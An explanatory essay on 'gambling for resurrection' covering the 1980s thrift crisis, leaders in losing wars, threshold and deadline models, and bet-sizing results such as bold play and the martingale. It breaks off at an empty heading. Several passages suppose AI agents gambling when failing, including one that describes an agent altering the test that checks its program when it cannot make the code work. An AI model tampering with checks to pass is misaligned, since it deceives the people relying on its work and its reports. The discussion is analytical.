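# Gambling for resurrection by people, institutions and AI agents

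## What gambling for resurrection is

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risky bet with a poor average return because it offers the only chance of escaping failure. Economists used the idea to explain why insolvent American savings institutions made reckless loans in the 1980s, and political scientists applied it to leaders who are losing wars. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, might also gamble this way when a task is going badly.

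For example, a bank might hold assets worth 90 and owe its creditors 100. If the owners keep the assets safe, the creditors take all 90 on the day of settlement and the owners get 0. The owners could instead take a gamble that turns the assets into 130 with probability 0.2 and into 60 with probability 0.8. The assets would then be worth 0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 60 = 74 on average, a loss of 16. The owners still do better by gambling. If the gamble succeeds, they pay the creditors 100 and keep 30, and if it fails, they get 0, the same as if they had kept the assets safe, so they average 6. The creditors average 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, down from 90. Of the 22 they lose, 6 goes to the owners and 16 is the average loss in the value of the assets.

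### Basic terms

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely outcomes spread. The safe assets have a variance of 0. The gamble has a variance of 0.2 × 56² + 0.8 × 14² = 784, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 28.

A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more spread out without changing their average. An asset worth 146 with probability 0.2 and 76 with probability 0.8 is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 90, and it would raise the owners' average from 0 to 9.2. The gamble in the example is the same spread with 16 subtracted from both outcomes. The subtraction costs the owners only 3.2 on average, because they collect in one case out of five, and the creditors bear the other 12.8. This is why a low average does little to deter the owners. An agent is variance-seeking if it prefers the wider spread even when the average is no better.

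Limited liability means that an agent's own loss stops at a floor and others bear the rest. The owners' floor is 0. If they had to cover any shortfall themselves, they would lose 10 by playing safe and 26 on average by gambling, so they would play safe.

A threshold payoff depends only on whether a line is reached, as in pass-fail grading. Suppose the bank's manager keeps her job if the bank can pay its debts and loses it otherwise, and the bank can choose a second gamble worth 105 with probability 0.3 and 60 otherwise. The owners prefer the original gamble because they would average only 1.5 from the new one. The manager prefers the new one because it gives her a 0.3 chance of keeping her job, compared with 0.2 under the original. Unlike the owners, whose payoff under limited liability also depends on the size of a win, she cares only about its probability.

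Whether the bet appeals to a bank depends on how close the bank is to insolvency. The table shows four banks that each owe 100 and face the same bet, a gain of 40 with probability 0.2 or a loss of 30 with probability 0.8.

| Assets | Owners, playing safe | Owners, gambling | Creditors, playing safe | Creditors, gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 6 | 90 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 100 | 76 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 84 |
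| 150 | 50 | 34 | 100 | 100 |

With assets of 110, the owners are indifferent between gambling and safety. Above that they refuse to gamble, and at 150 they would bear the whole average loss of 16 themselves. Between 100 and 110, they gamble even though the bank is solvent. Franchise value, the future profit or standing that an agent forfeits if it fails, can hold them back. With assets of 105, gambling gives the owners 9 and safety gives them 5. If staying in business is worth a further 10 to them, safety is worth 15 and gambling 11.

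### Where the term comes from

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in deposits and lent them out as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates climbed around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 of them were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. Regulators let many of these thrifts stay open, and because a federal fund guaranteed deposits up to $100,000, savers had little reason to withdraw their money.

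In *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform* (1987), the economist Edward Kane described how the guarantee let insolvent thrifts place last-minute bets at the taxpayer's expense. He repeated an existing comparison with the "Hail Mary" pass, the long, hopeful throw of a football team that is about to lose. He also wrote that another failure could hardly hurt the managers' careers further, while a rescue against the odds would make their names, which is close to a threshold payoff. Kane's *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987) called such institutions "zombies", and Barry Popik's *Zombie Bank* cites a dictionary editor who thought Kane had apparently coined the term.

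The phrase "gambling for resurrection" was current by the end of the 1980s. Romer and Weingast (1991) used it in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, a paper for a May 1990 conference. They put it in quotation marks as something others said, and they credited Kane with "zombie" but nobody with the phrase. They argued that Congress had allowed the gambling by keeping the insurance fund too short of money to close insolvent thrifts and by pressing regulators to be lenient. The FDIC's history cites an estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, compared with an eventual cost of about $160 billion for the whole crisis. Gambling does not account for all of that difference, since fraud and a collapse in property prices in the oil states also ruined thrifts.

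Kane later applied the idea to regulators. Kane's *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (1989) argues that the officials who run an insurance fund have reason to tolerate their clients' last bets, because an official who hides the losses long enough can leave for a better job with a clean reputation. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, describe the leniency itself as a bet that crippled thrifts would find a safe way to grow out of trouble.

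The standard reference in political science is Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), which formally models a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do. The citizens cannot tell whether going to war was sensible at the time, so they have to keep or remove the leader based on how the war turns out. Downs and Rocke find it paradoxical that this rule, which discourages reckless wars, also gives a leader whose war is failing a reason to continue past the point at which well-informed citizens would stop, because stopping means losing office.

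### A four-part test

Many things look like gambling for resurrection from a distance. The pattern is present when all four of these hold:

1. The agent is behind a line that matters to it.
2. Further loss costs it little.
3. It picks a riskier option whose mean is no better.
4. Its risk grows as failure nears.

The mean in the third condition must be the mean of what is at stake, such as the bank's assets, the outcome of the war or the quality of the work, rather than the mean of the agent's own reward. The gamble raises the bank owners' average payoff from 0 to 6, so by that measure it is a good choice. The harm appears only when the creditors' money is counted too.

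The second condition fails more often than the bank example suggests. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) list reasons for even a troubled bank to avoid further losses. Managers have reputations to protect and may dislike risk, depositors can run, lenders can write restrictions into their contracts, regulators can step in, and the bank may have franchise value left to save. They doubt that distressed American banks usually gamble.

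A 2011 argument about Bank of America shows how hard it can be to establish the other two conditions from outside. In Credit Slips' *Is Bank of America Gambling on Resurrection*, Adam Levitin noted that the stock market valued the bank at around $65 billion, while its books showed equity of $220 billion. He inferred that it might be insolvent and that it was betting on a recovery by selling insurance against default by European governments. Readers replied that he had no figures for the bank's own position, and that banks nobody thought insolvent were doing the same thing, which, if true, means his argument doesn't support the fourth condition. One reader added that a seller of insurance usually collects a small premium and occasionally takes an enormous loss. Such a position is risky, but it wouldn't help an insolvent bank, because even the best outcome is too small to make the bank solvent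 again.

### Three explanations

An agent can meet all four conditions for quite different reasons.

As in the bank example, the payoff explanation is that the floor or the threshold makes gambling the agent's best choice. The agent doesn't need to feel any emotion or calculate anything. Developers often train AI agents by outcome-based reinforcement, which rewards an attempt for its final result regardless of the steps, and a model could learn to gamble that way without working out the odds. If this explanation is right, the gambling should stop when someone removes the floor or moves the threshold out of reach.

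A psychological explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the position they started from, and some will take bad bets to get back to it (the break-even effect). Loss chasing, in which a gambler raises the stake after a loss to win it back, is a familiar example. If this is the cause, people should keep gambling even when limited liability no longer caps their losses. Limited liability cannot explain why an owner who must cover the bank's whole shortfall would still prefer an average loss of 26 to a sure loss of 10.

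Imitation is a third possible cause, and it applies only to language models. These models are first trained to predict text that people have written, which includes many gamblers who double their stakes and traders who hide their losses. A model given a story about a losing streak may continue it in the usual way even though it has nothing at stake. If so, its behaviour should depend more on the wording of the story than on the payoffs in it. But wording also affects human choices, so sensitivity to wording is not enough to establish imitation. Testing the same model before and after training on rewards would give better evidence. Imitation is the likely source if the model already gambles before that training, while gambling that appears or grows with outcome-based reinforcement probably comes from the payoff. Two or all three of these causes could also act together.

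### Patterns that look similar

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what has already been spent on it. A firm that keeps funding a doomed product to justify its past spending is escalating, even if it is not close to a failure threshold and the next round of funding carries no unusual risk. Replacing the decision-maker helps to separate escalation from gambling for resurrection. Suppose the newcomer spent none of the earlier money but will be dismissed on the same terms if the project fails. Escalation should then stop, but gambling for resurrection should continue because the newcomer faces the same payoff.

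Ordinary risk tolerance depends less on an agent's situation. Some agents like risk and take the same bets whether they are ahead or behind, so a single bold bet made in trouble is weak evidence of gambling for resurrection. To tell the two apart, we have to compare the bet with those that the same agent, or a similar one, makes when it is not in trouble.

Simple error is harder to rule out. The agent may believe that the gamble pays off on average, in which case it has misjudged the odds and would stop if it learned the true ones. The regulators of the early 1980s are hard to classify. According to the FDIC, many officials believed that the thrifts were insolvent only on paper and would recover once interest rates came down. That would make their leniency a bad forecast, whereas Kane saw it as a bet with other people's money. The forecast was also partly right, because interest rates became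 much more stable after 1983, but Kane and Yu note that bad loans were by then a separate and growing problem.

### When breaking a rule counts as a gamble

Failing agents often cheat, and cheating can be a bet. Suppose that passing a test is worth 10 to a student, that cheating goes undetected with probability 0.6, and that a student caught cheating fails and receives an extra penalty. A student who is certain to fail honestly gains on average from cheating if the extra penalty is below 15. A student with a 0.9 chance of passing honestly expects 9 without cheating and at most 6 with it, so that student follows the rules even if there is no extra penalty. The failing student's cheating fits the four-part test because the outcome is uncertain, being caught is only a little worse than the failure that was coming anyway, and the result is worth less than an honest one to whoever relies on it.

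Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) distinguishes thrift owners who gambled from owners who bankrupted their thrifts for profit. The second kind of owner is not gambling, because his gain is certain. If he can pay himself more than the firm is truly worth, he takes the money and lets the firm default. Had the owners of the example bank been able to pay themselves 10 before it closed, they would have preferred that to a gamble worth 6. As evidence, Akerlof and Romer point to thrifts that kept no proper loan records and sometimes did not ask borrowers to fill in an application. An owner who hoped his loans would be repaid would not lend like that. Their argument best fits thrifts tightly controlled by a single owner. They concede that many thrifts with scattered shareholders did not take part in looting, so gambling may still explain what happened at those.

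The distinction also applies to AI agents. An agent that cannot get a program to work might alter the test that checks it. If the agent was going to fail anyway and someone may inspect the change, altering the test is a gamble. If nobody will ever look, it is a sure gain and closer to looting. The agent's other option is honest failure, which means stopping and reporting that it has not done or cannot do the task. Under a threshold payoff, honest failure earns the agent 0, the same as safe assets earn the bank's owners.

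## Models of thresholds and deadlines

Whether an agent gains from a wider spread of outcomes depends on the shape of its payoff around its current position. If each extra unit of outcome is worth less than the one before (a concave payoff), a fair bet leaves the agent worse off, because a loss lowers its payoff more than an equal gain raises it. The reverse is true if each extra unit is worth more than the one before (a convex payoff). The owners of the example bank have a convex payoff around 100, since they lose nothing from a fall below 100 and keep all of any rise above it.

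*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a smaller example. An agent can take a sure 1 or flip a coin to gain or lose 10. The flip averages 0, so an agent that bears its own losses takes the sure 1. An agent that never has to pay the 10 expects 5 from the flip, so it flips. In a single round, limited liability doesn't change the choice if the agent has more than 8 of its own money to lose.

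### Ahead of the line and behind it

A threshold payoff is convex just below the line and concave just above it, so the same agent can want variance when it is below the line and avoid it when it is above. For example, if an agent's final score follows a bell curve whose average is 5 points below the pass mark, it passes 15.9% of the time with a standard deviation of 5 and 30.9% of the time with a standard deviation of 10. For an agent whose average is 5 points above the mark, the wider spread cuts the chance of passing from 84.1% to 69.1%. The trailing agent would also accept a lower average to get the wider spread, since its average could drop another 5 points before its chance of passing fell back to 15.9%.

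*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), a study of war leaders, describes a way to find the best fair gamble for any payoff curve. A string stretched over the top of the curve touches the bumps and bridges the dips. Where the string lies on the curve, the agent should not gamble. Where it runs above the curve, the best gamble has two outcomes, the nearest points on either side where the string meets the curve.

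A string pulled tight over the graph of a pass-fail payoff, with the pass line at 100 and a floor at 0, rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 and is flat after that. An agent at 40 should therefore stake everything on a gamble that ends at 100 with probability 0.4 and at 0 otherwise. No fair gamble gives a higher chance of reaching 100, because that would need an average above 40. An agent already at 100 or more gains nothing by gambling.

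### A deadline worked backwards

Most failing agents have several moves left, and how much they should gamble depends on how many. Suppose a player has three rounds to reach a target score. In each round, a safe move adds 1 point, while a risky move adds 3 points with probability 0.25 and otherwise subtracts 1. The risky move adds 0 on average, so it gives a lower expected score than the safe move, but the player cares only about reaching the target.

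Backward induction means solving the last round first and using the answer to solve the round before it. With one round left and 1 point to go, the player makes the safe move and passes. With 2 or 3 points to go, only the risky move gives a chance of passing, and it works 25% of the time. With 4 or more to go, the player fails with either move.

With two rounds left, the player compares the positions each move leads to. Suppose the player needs 5 more points. The safe move leaves 4 to gain in the last round, which is impossible. The risky move has a 25% chance of leaving 2, and the chance of gaining those in the last round is also 25%, so the player's chance of passing is 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. The same steps fill in the rest of the table, which gives the chance of passing under the best play.

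| Points to go | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 6.25% | 29.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

With three rounds left and 3 points to go, safe play passes for certain, while gambling first would cut the chance of passing to 43.75%. With 4 points to go, a safe first move leaves 3 to go with two rounds left, and the chance of passing is then 25%. Gambling first raises it to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.0625, or 29.7%. If the gamble succeeds, the player has 1 point to go and can stop gambling. If it fails, the player can still pass by winning both remaining gambles, which accounts for the extra 4.7 percentage points.

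A higher chance of passing comes with a lower average score. Three safe moves score 3 and never pass. Two safe moves and a final gamble average 2 points and pass 25% of the time. Gambling first, and continuing to gamble after a miss while a pass is still possible, averages about 1.1 points and passes 29.7% of the time. For someone who relies on the score rather than the pass, the quality of the work is then almost two thirds lower than with three safe moves.

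To an observer, this player would also look like a loss chaser, because a miss on the first gamble leads straight to a second one. But the player feels nothing about the loss and has no wish to get back to the starting score. The moves here have fixed sizes. In models of repeated bets the stake can vary too, which gives the player more options.

Behavioural ecologists have a version of this argument for animals. Suppose a small bird has to find enough food before dusk to survive the night and has time for five more visits to a feeding place. One place always yields 2 seeds and another yields 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the averages are the same. If the bird needs 10 more seeds, it will certainly survive by visiting only the steady place, but has an even chance if it visits only the variable one. If it needs 11, it will certainly die if it visits only the steady place, but still has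 an even chance at the variable one. The rule is that an animal that expects to meet its needs should choose the steady source, and one that expects to fall short should choose the variable one. The bird need not calculate anything, because natural selection can favour the habit. Experiments have supported the rule only unevenly. It should hold best for small animals that can starve in a single night, because animals with fat reserves can survive a poor day and so face no sharp threshold.

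### Running out of time when the bet can change continuously

In *Reaching goals by a deadline*, which first appeared in 1999, Browne (2016) solved the problem for an investor who can adjust a position at every moment. The investor wants only to maximize the probability of having at least a certain sum on a certain date, and can hold cash or a risky asset that is expected to earn more than cash.

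The best plan is to copy a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the asset ends above a set price and nothing if it ends below. The investor sets that price so that the option costs exactly what they have. With an interest rate of zero, the amount to hold in the risky asset at any moment is

G × φ(Φ⁻¹(w/G)) / (σ√τ)

where G is the goal, w is current wealth, σ is the asset's volatility and τ is the time left. Φ⁻¹(w/G) converts the fraction of the goal already in hand into a number of standard deviations, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that number. For a goal of 100 and a yearly volatility of 20%, the holdings are as follows.

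| Current wealth | One year left | Three months left | One week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 199 | 399 | 1,438 |
| 90 | 88 | 175 | 633 |
| 99 | 13 | 27 | 96 |

An investor who is halfway to the goal with a year left should hold four times their wealth in the asset, borrowing three-quarters of the money. With a week left, they should hold almost 29 times their wealth. The position grows as the deadline approaches because a smaller one can no longer move wealth far enough in time. It shrinks to zero as wealth reaches the goal.

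The asset's expected return affects the chance of success but does not appear in the formula for the holding. If the asset is expected to beat cash by 4 percentage points a year, the investor with 90 and a year left reaches 100 about 93% of the time. In the other 7% of cases they lose all 90, because falling short by 1 counts the same as losing everything. With almost no extra return, the chance falls to about 90%, the most that a fair gamble could give.

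Browne's investor isn't quite gambling for resurrection, because the asset has a better average return than cash. The result does isolate the effect of a deadline, which makes the size of the position depend on the distance to the goal and the time left. It assumes unlimited borrowing and continuous trading. No real lender would finance 29 times an investor's wealth a week before the deadline, so borrowing limits should keep real exposure far below these figures.

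### Owners who gamble with creditors' money

In the bank example, the owners had one bet on offer. Dybvig and Hou, in *Gambling for Redemption or Ripoff, and the Impact of Superpriority*, let a firm's owners choose any fair gamble they like and ask how big a gamble they would choose. They make these assumptions:

- The firm has some cash today and a debt that is due now.
- If it pays the debt, the owners keep the rest of the cash and the firm's continuation value, meaning what its future business is worth to them.
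- If it cannot pay, the owners lose the continuation value, the creditors take what is left, and bankruptcy destroys part of it.
- The owners can gamble with the cash at fair odds before the debt is paid, but cannot end up with less than zero.

The answer depends on whether the continuation value is larger than the debt. Suppose the firm has 40 in cash, owes 100 and has a continuation value of 150. Suppose bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the cash and the firm has nothing else creditors could sell. Without a gamble, the creditors get 32 and the owners get nothing. The owners' best gamble turns the 40 into exactly 100 with probability 0.4 and into 0 otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 150 = 60 to them and 40 to the creditors. Dybvig and Hou call this gambling for redemption. The owners gamble just enough to stay in business, because aiming for more cash would lower the chance of keeping the 150,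 and each extra unit is worth only 1 to them.

Hou's *Gambling for redemption or ripoff?* (2022) gives an example from the early days of Federal Express. The company had $5,000 in the bank and a $24,000 fuel bill due on Monday, so its founder, Fred Smith, took the money to Las Vegas and came back with $32,000. At fair odds he had about a 21% chance of reaching $24,000. The bet resembles gambling for resurrection but fails the third condition of the four-part test. A company that could keep flying was worth far more than the money at stake, and once we count that value, the bet had a better average outcome than doing nothing.

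If the continuation value is only 50, the owners have little reason to gamble just for the 100 they owe, since they would hand over all of it to keep something worth 50. They do better with a riskier gamble. One that turns 40 into 1,000 with probability 0.04 gives them 0.04 × (900 + 50) = 38 on average, compared with 20 from gambling just enough to survive. The creditors get 4 on average. Dybvig and Hou call this gambling for ripoff, and in their model it tempts even owners who could pay their debt. The owners of a firm with 120 in cash would get 70 if they paid the debt and an average of 114 if they gambled for 1,000, while the creditors' average share would fall from 100 to 12. The effect on creditors is close to that of the looting Akerlof and Romer described, although the owners still have to win a bet to collect.

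Dybvig and Hou conclude that redemption benefits creditors as well as owners, but this holds only if bankruptcy destroys enough value. Suppose the first firm also has equipment that would sell for 50, and bankruptcy still destroys a fifth of the firm's assets. The creditors would get 72 if the firm closed at once and an average of 64 if the owners gambled the cash, so they would prefer to close it.

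American law on derivatives affects whether a firm gambles for redemption or for ripoff. Bankruptcy normally freezes a failed firm's assets, so nobody will accept them as a stake from a firm about to fail. Congress exempted derivatives and repos (short-term loans secured on securities) from the freeze, an advantage that critics call superpriority. Owners can therefore stake the firm's other assets along with its cash. If the firm with a continuation value of 150 can pledge assets worth 60, gambling for ripoff gives its owners close to 100, compared with about 94 from the best gamble that aims only at survival. Without the exemption, the firm would have gambled for redemption.

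### Leaders who lose office if they settle

In Downs and Rocke's model, a leader whose war is failing keeps fighting because citizens, who know less than the leader, judge leaders by outcomes. The citizens want to deter leaders who are too passive as well as those who fight too readily. Even if no leader gambled, judging by outcomes would sometimes lead them to dismiss a good leader who made the best decision in a hard case and was unlucky.

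Goemans and Fey show that leaders can gamble for resurrection without hidden information. In their model, everyone knows how the war is going. Two countries fight over something they can divide in any proportion. Each leader depends on a group of supporters, and each supporter is more likely to back the leader if the country gets a larger share. A leader stays in office if at least half of the group backs them. Leaders care only about office and don't seek risk for its own sake.

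These assumptions are enough to produce both caution and recklessness. Suppose a leader needs the support of at least half of a group of 200, and each member backs the leader with the same probability. If that probability is 45%, the leader survives about 9% of the time. A gamble that moves it to 40% or 50% with equal odds raises the chance of survival to about 27%. If the probability is 55%, the leader survives about 93% of the time, and a gamble that moves it to 50% or 60% with equal odds lowers the chance to about 76%.

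Goemans and Fey ask when the enemy's leader will prevent the gamble by offering better terms. In their model, the first leader makes an offer or gambles, and the second then accepts or gambles. Each leader may choose any gamble that leaves the expected share unchanged, such as moving troops from one part of the front to attack from another. Neither can remove risk that the other has added to the war.

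Suppose the war is going badly for the second country, which expects to end up with a share of 20%. Its leader needs two thirds to stay in office, and the first leader needs half. The second leader's best gamble wins two thirds with probability 0.3 and loses everything with probability 0.7. The first leader could get peace only by giving up about two thirds, which would mean losing office. Facing the gamble is better, because the first leader then survives 70% of the time. The war goes on even though both sides agree about their prospects. If the second leader needed only 40%, the first could offer that and keep 60%, and both would stay in office. More generally, when the groups of supporters are large, a trailing second leader gambles if the shares the two leaders need add up to more than the whole, and settles if they don't. A trailing first leader gambles in either case, because the second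 leader will not accept less than the share already expected from the war.

Citizens would do better in this model if they could promise not to punish a leader who was already behind, but the promise wouldn't be credible because they would have no reason to keep the leader after a bad outcome. Goemans and Fey also assume that gambles lose nothing on average, which isn't true of any real offensive. But the trailing leader strictly prefers the gamble and would still take it with some average loss, which makes it gambling for resurrection in the full sense.

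The share that a leader needs may depend on who started the war. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) argues that leaders whom the public can credibly link to the decision to fight are more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win. Prorok (2013) applies the idea to civil wars and expects such leaders to prolong losing ones. A successor who had no part in the decision could then accept terms that the original leader could not. This complicates the test that separates escalation of commitment from gambling for resurrection, since a new leader may stop fighting because their payoff is different, rather than because they have no past spending to justify.

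### What reverses the result

Franchise value is the usual explanation for why most banks don't gamble. Continuation value plays the same role in Dybvig and Hou's model, where a firm that can pay its debt takes no gamble if its continuation value exceeds the debt. But an insolvent bank that would otherwise lose its franchise has more reason to gamble when the franchise is valuable. The example bank with assets of 90 gains 6 from its gamble, or 8 if staying in business is worth a further 10 to its owners. A large franchise value still discourages ripoffs, which have very long odds.

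Punishment that grows with the size of the loss also makes gambling less attractive. In the deadline example, suppose that each point is worth 1 to the player and that reaching the target brings a bonus. With three rounds left and 4 points to go, the player never gambles if the bonus is below 4, gambles once if it is between 4 and 20, and keeps gambling after a miss if it is above 20. A constant penalty for each lost point discourages gambling here because the risky move yields 1 point less on average than the safe one.

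Such a charge does not work when the gamble's average payoff is at least as good as the safe option's. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's problem to investors who also care how far short they fall, with penalties based on different powers of the shortfall. Browne's investor can be thought of as buying payouts in different possible futures, some of which offer more probability for the price than others. If each unit of shortfall carries the same penalty, the investor buys enough to reach the goal in the best-value futures and nothing in the others, which is the same all-or-nothing plan as before. If the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, the first units of payout in a future that has none become the most valuable, so the investor spreads the money across more futures.

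Goemans and Fey suggest, as an extension of their model, that total defeat might be much worse for a leader than a moderate defeat. The trailing leader who had a 0.3 chance of winning two thirds would refuse that gamble if the loss from total defeat exceeded three sevenths of the value of office. The leader might still look for a milder gamble. One that risks falling to a share of 10%, rather than to nothing, has about an 18% chance of success.

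*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) recounts the economist James Mirrlees's result that an employer who could use unlimited rewards and penalties could stop a worker from shirking. In practice the law caps penalties, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum wage however badly the work goes. Mirrlees's result concerns effort rather than risk, but a cap weakens deterrence of risk-taking in the same way, because an agent already receiving the minimum can't lose any more.

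A trailing agent has a reason to stay close to the threshold if it might be rescued without gambling. Suppose the player with three rounds left and 4 points to go knows that the examiner may forgive a shortfall of one point at the end. Three safe moves are then enough whenever the examiner is lenient. If the chance of leniency is above 4/13, or about 31%, safe play is best from the first move. Below that, the player still gambles. The leniency has to favour players who end up close, because an examiner who might pass everybody regardless of score gives the player no reason to be careful.

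Repeated play can change the worker's choice through the same calculation. If the probability that an employer keeps a worker who finishes one point short is above 4/13, and the employer dismisses anyone who finishes lower, the worker should play safe. If the employer dismisses everyone who fails, the prospect of a longer job only makes passing more valuable, so it doesn't discourage gambling.

Lenders can respond over time too. In Dybvig and Hou's one-period model, superpriority helps the owners because the size of the debt is fixed and the creditors cannot react. In their multi-period version, investors foresee the ripoff and pay less for the firm's bonds, and superpriority usually lowers the firm's value. Hou expects owners to protect themselves by using more secured and short-term debt. She notes some evidence that firms have done so, but says the theory still needs more rigorous testing.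 This discipline acts before the loan is made, so once a firm has borrowed and its prospects have collapsed, its owners face the one-period problem again.

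## Models of bet sizing

After a loss, a gambler can raise the stake, keep it the same or lower it. The best choice depends on what the gambler wants and on whether the odds are favourable.

### Doubling after each loss

In the martingale, a betting system popular in eighteenth-century France, the gambler doubles the stake after every loss and returns to the first stake after a win. An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and 2 green, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time. Suppose a player starts each round with 1 dollar on red and can afford ten losses in a row, with stakes doubling from 1 dollar to 512. If the first win comes on the fourth spin, the player has lost 7 dollars, wins 8 and finishes 1 dollar ahead. A first win on any of the other nine spins also leaves the player 1 dollar ahead.

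The player loses the round only if all ten spins lose, which happens with probability (20/38)¹⁰, or about 0.16%. The player therefore wins 1 dollar about 99.8% of the time and loses 1,023 dollars otherwise, for an average loss of about 67 cents a round. The casino keeps an average of 1/19 of every dollar staked, whatever happened on earlier spins. Doubling only increases the amount staked, which averages 12.73 dollars a round.

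After 100 rounds, 85% of players have won every round and are 100 dollars ahead. The other 15% are at least 924 dollars behind, and the average loss across all players is 67 dollars. Someone who sees only the results cannot tell a lucky doubler from a person with a safe income of 1 dollar a round. The stakes are more revealing, because in 100 rounds a player will on average reach a bet of 64 dollars twice, each time trying to finish the round 1 dollar ahead.

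Selling insurance, as Bank of America did, or selling options produces the same pattern of results. Lleo and Ziemba note in *How to lose money in derivatives* that such a position grows quickly when the market moves the wrong way, and that large institutions often do not demand collateral from each other as this happens, so losses can build up without any visible sign. Traders can also double deliberately, and Brown and Steenbeek (2000) suggest in *Doubling* that Nick Leeson did so before Barings bank collapsed. A trader who collects a bonus for each winning period while the employer covers the rare disaster has limited liability, so the strategy can pay the trader well even though it loses money on average.

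### Gambler's ruin

A different approach is to keep the stake constant. Suppose a gambler bets 1 dollar at a time until reaching a goal of a dollars or going broke. Let p be the chance of winning each bet, q = 1 − p the chance of losing it, and f(x) the chance of reaching the goal from x dollars. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, starts from the fact that the next bet leaves the gambler facing the same problem with 1 dollar more or less:

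f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1)

Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each extra dollar therefore adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the dollar before it. A gambler with nothing has no chance, so f(x) is the sum of x of these steps. The chance at the goal is 1, which fixes the size of the first step. Adding up the steps gives

f(x) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

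In a fair game all the steps are equal, and the chance is x/a.

At roulette, q/p is 10/9. A gambler who wants to turn 50 dollars into 100 with 1-dollar bets succeeds about 0.5% of the time. The same formula works for larger bets if we count money in units of the bet size. For example, betting 10 dollars at a time to get from 50 to 100 is the same problem as betting 1 dollar at a time to get from 5 to 10.

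| Stake | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of spins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 940 | 49.49 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 92 | 24.15 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 24 | 12.87 |
| 25 | 44.8% | 4 | 5.25 |
| 50 | 47.4% | 1 | 2.63 |

Small stakes do badly because the gambler has to make many bets and loses an average of 1/19 of the stake on each. A single 50-dollar bet gives the best chance of success and the smallest average loss of the five. Only walking away has a smaller average loss, but it gives the gambler no chance of reaching 100 dollars.

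### Bold play

In *Inequalities for Stochastic Processes*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a single large bet is the best choice here. Under bold play, the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Their theorem is that no other strategy gives a higher chance of reaching the goal under these conditions:

- The bets pay even money, are independent of each other, and each have the same chance of winning, which is no more than one half.
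- The gambler can stake any amount up to their current fortune.
- The gambler cares only about reaching a fixed goal and has no deadline.

The proof rests on a test that works for any strategy. A strategy is optimal if, from any starting fortune, replacing only the next stake with another allowed stake and then returning to the strategy never improves the chance of success. To see why, suppose a second gambler plays differently, and after each bet we calculate their chance of success if they switched to the original strategy. If the strategy passes the test, this chance never rises on average. It ends at 1 if the second gambler reaches the goal and at 0 if they go broke, so its average final value is their actual chance of success, which therefore can't exceed that of the original strategy. Siegrist's proof consists mostly of showing that bold play passes this test.

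A bold player who is close to the goal raises the stake after a loss. A player with 90 dollars and a goal of 100 stakes 10, and if that bet loses, the player is 20 short and stakes 20. The martingale is the same strategy with a very close goal. A player with 1,023 dollars who bets 1 dollar and doubles the stake after each loss is playing boldly for 1,024. By the theorem, no strategy gives that player a better chance at roulette than this one's 99.8%, while 1-dollar bets would reach 1,024 only about 90% of the time. Doubling is still a bad way to earn money, because the player loses on average.

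Other strategies can match bold play. With 60 dollars and a goal of 100, a bold player stakes 40. Siegrist describes a strategy that stakes only 10 at this point, and both reach 100 about 56.5% of the time at roulette. A gambler using the second strategy tries to reach 100 without falling to 50, and stakes everything after falling to 50. So a small bet does not show that a gambler is being careful, because the large bet may come later.

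*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) reviews how far the theorem extends. Bold play is still best if the gambler can bet only whole dollars, or if the bets pay other odds that are equally unfavourable on average. It may not be best if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune, or if the casino limits the stake. Suppose the limit is 30 dollars, the goal is 100 and the gambler has 49. If the gambler bets 30, as in bold play, and loses, three straight wins raise the remaining 19 only to 38, 68 and then 98. If the gambler bets 29 and loses, three straight wins raise the remaining 20 to 40, 70 and then 100. The lower stake is therefore better when each bet is unlikely enough to win.

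The advice reverses when the odds favour the gambler. With a minimum bet and no deadline, betting the minimum each time then gives the best chance of reaching a goal. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wants to turn 100 dollars into 200 with bets that win 60% of the time. Bold play stakes all 100 dollars at once and succeeds 60% of the time. Bets of 1 dollar are almost certain to succeed but take 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of current wealth succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. A deadline would again favour larger stakes, as in Browne's problem.

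### Staking for long-run growth

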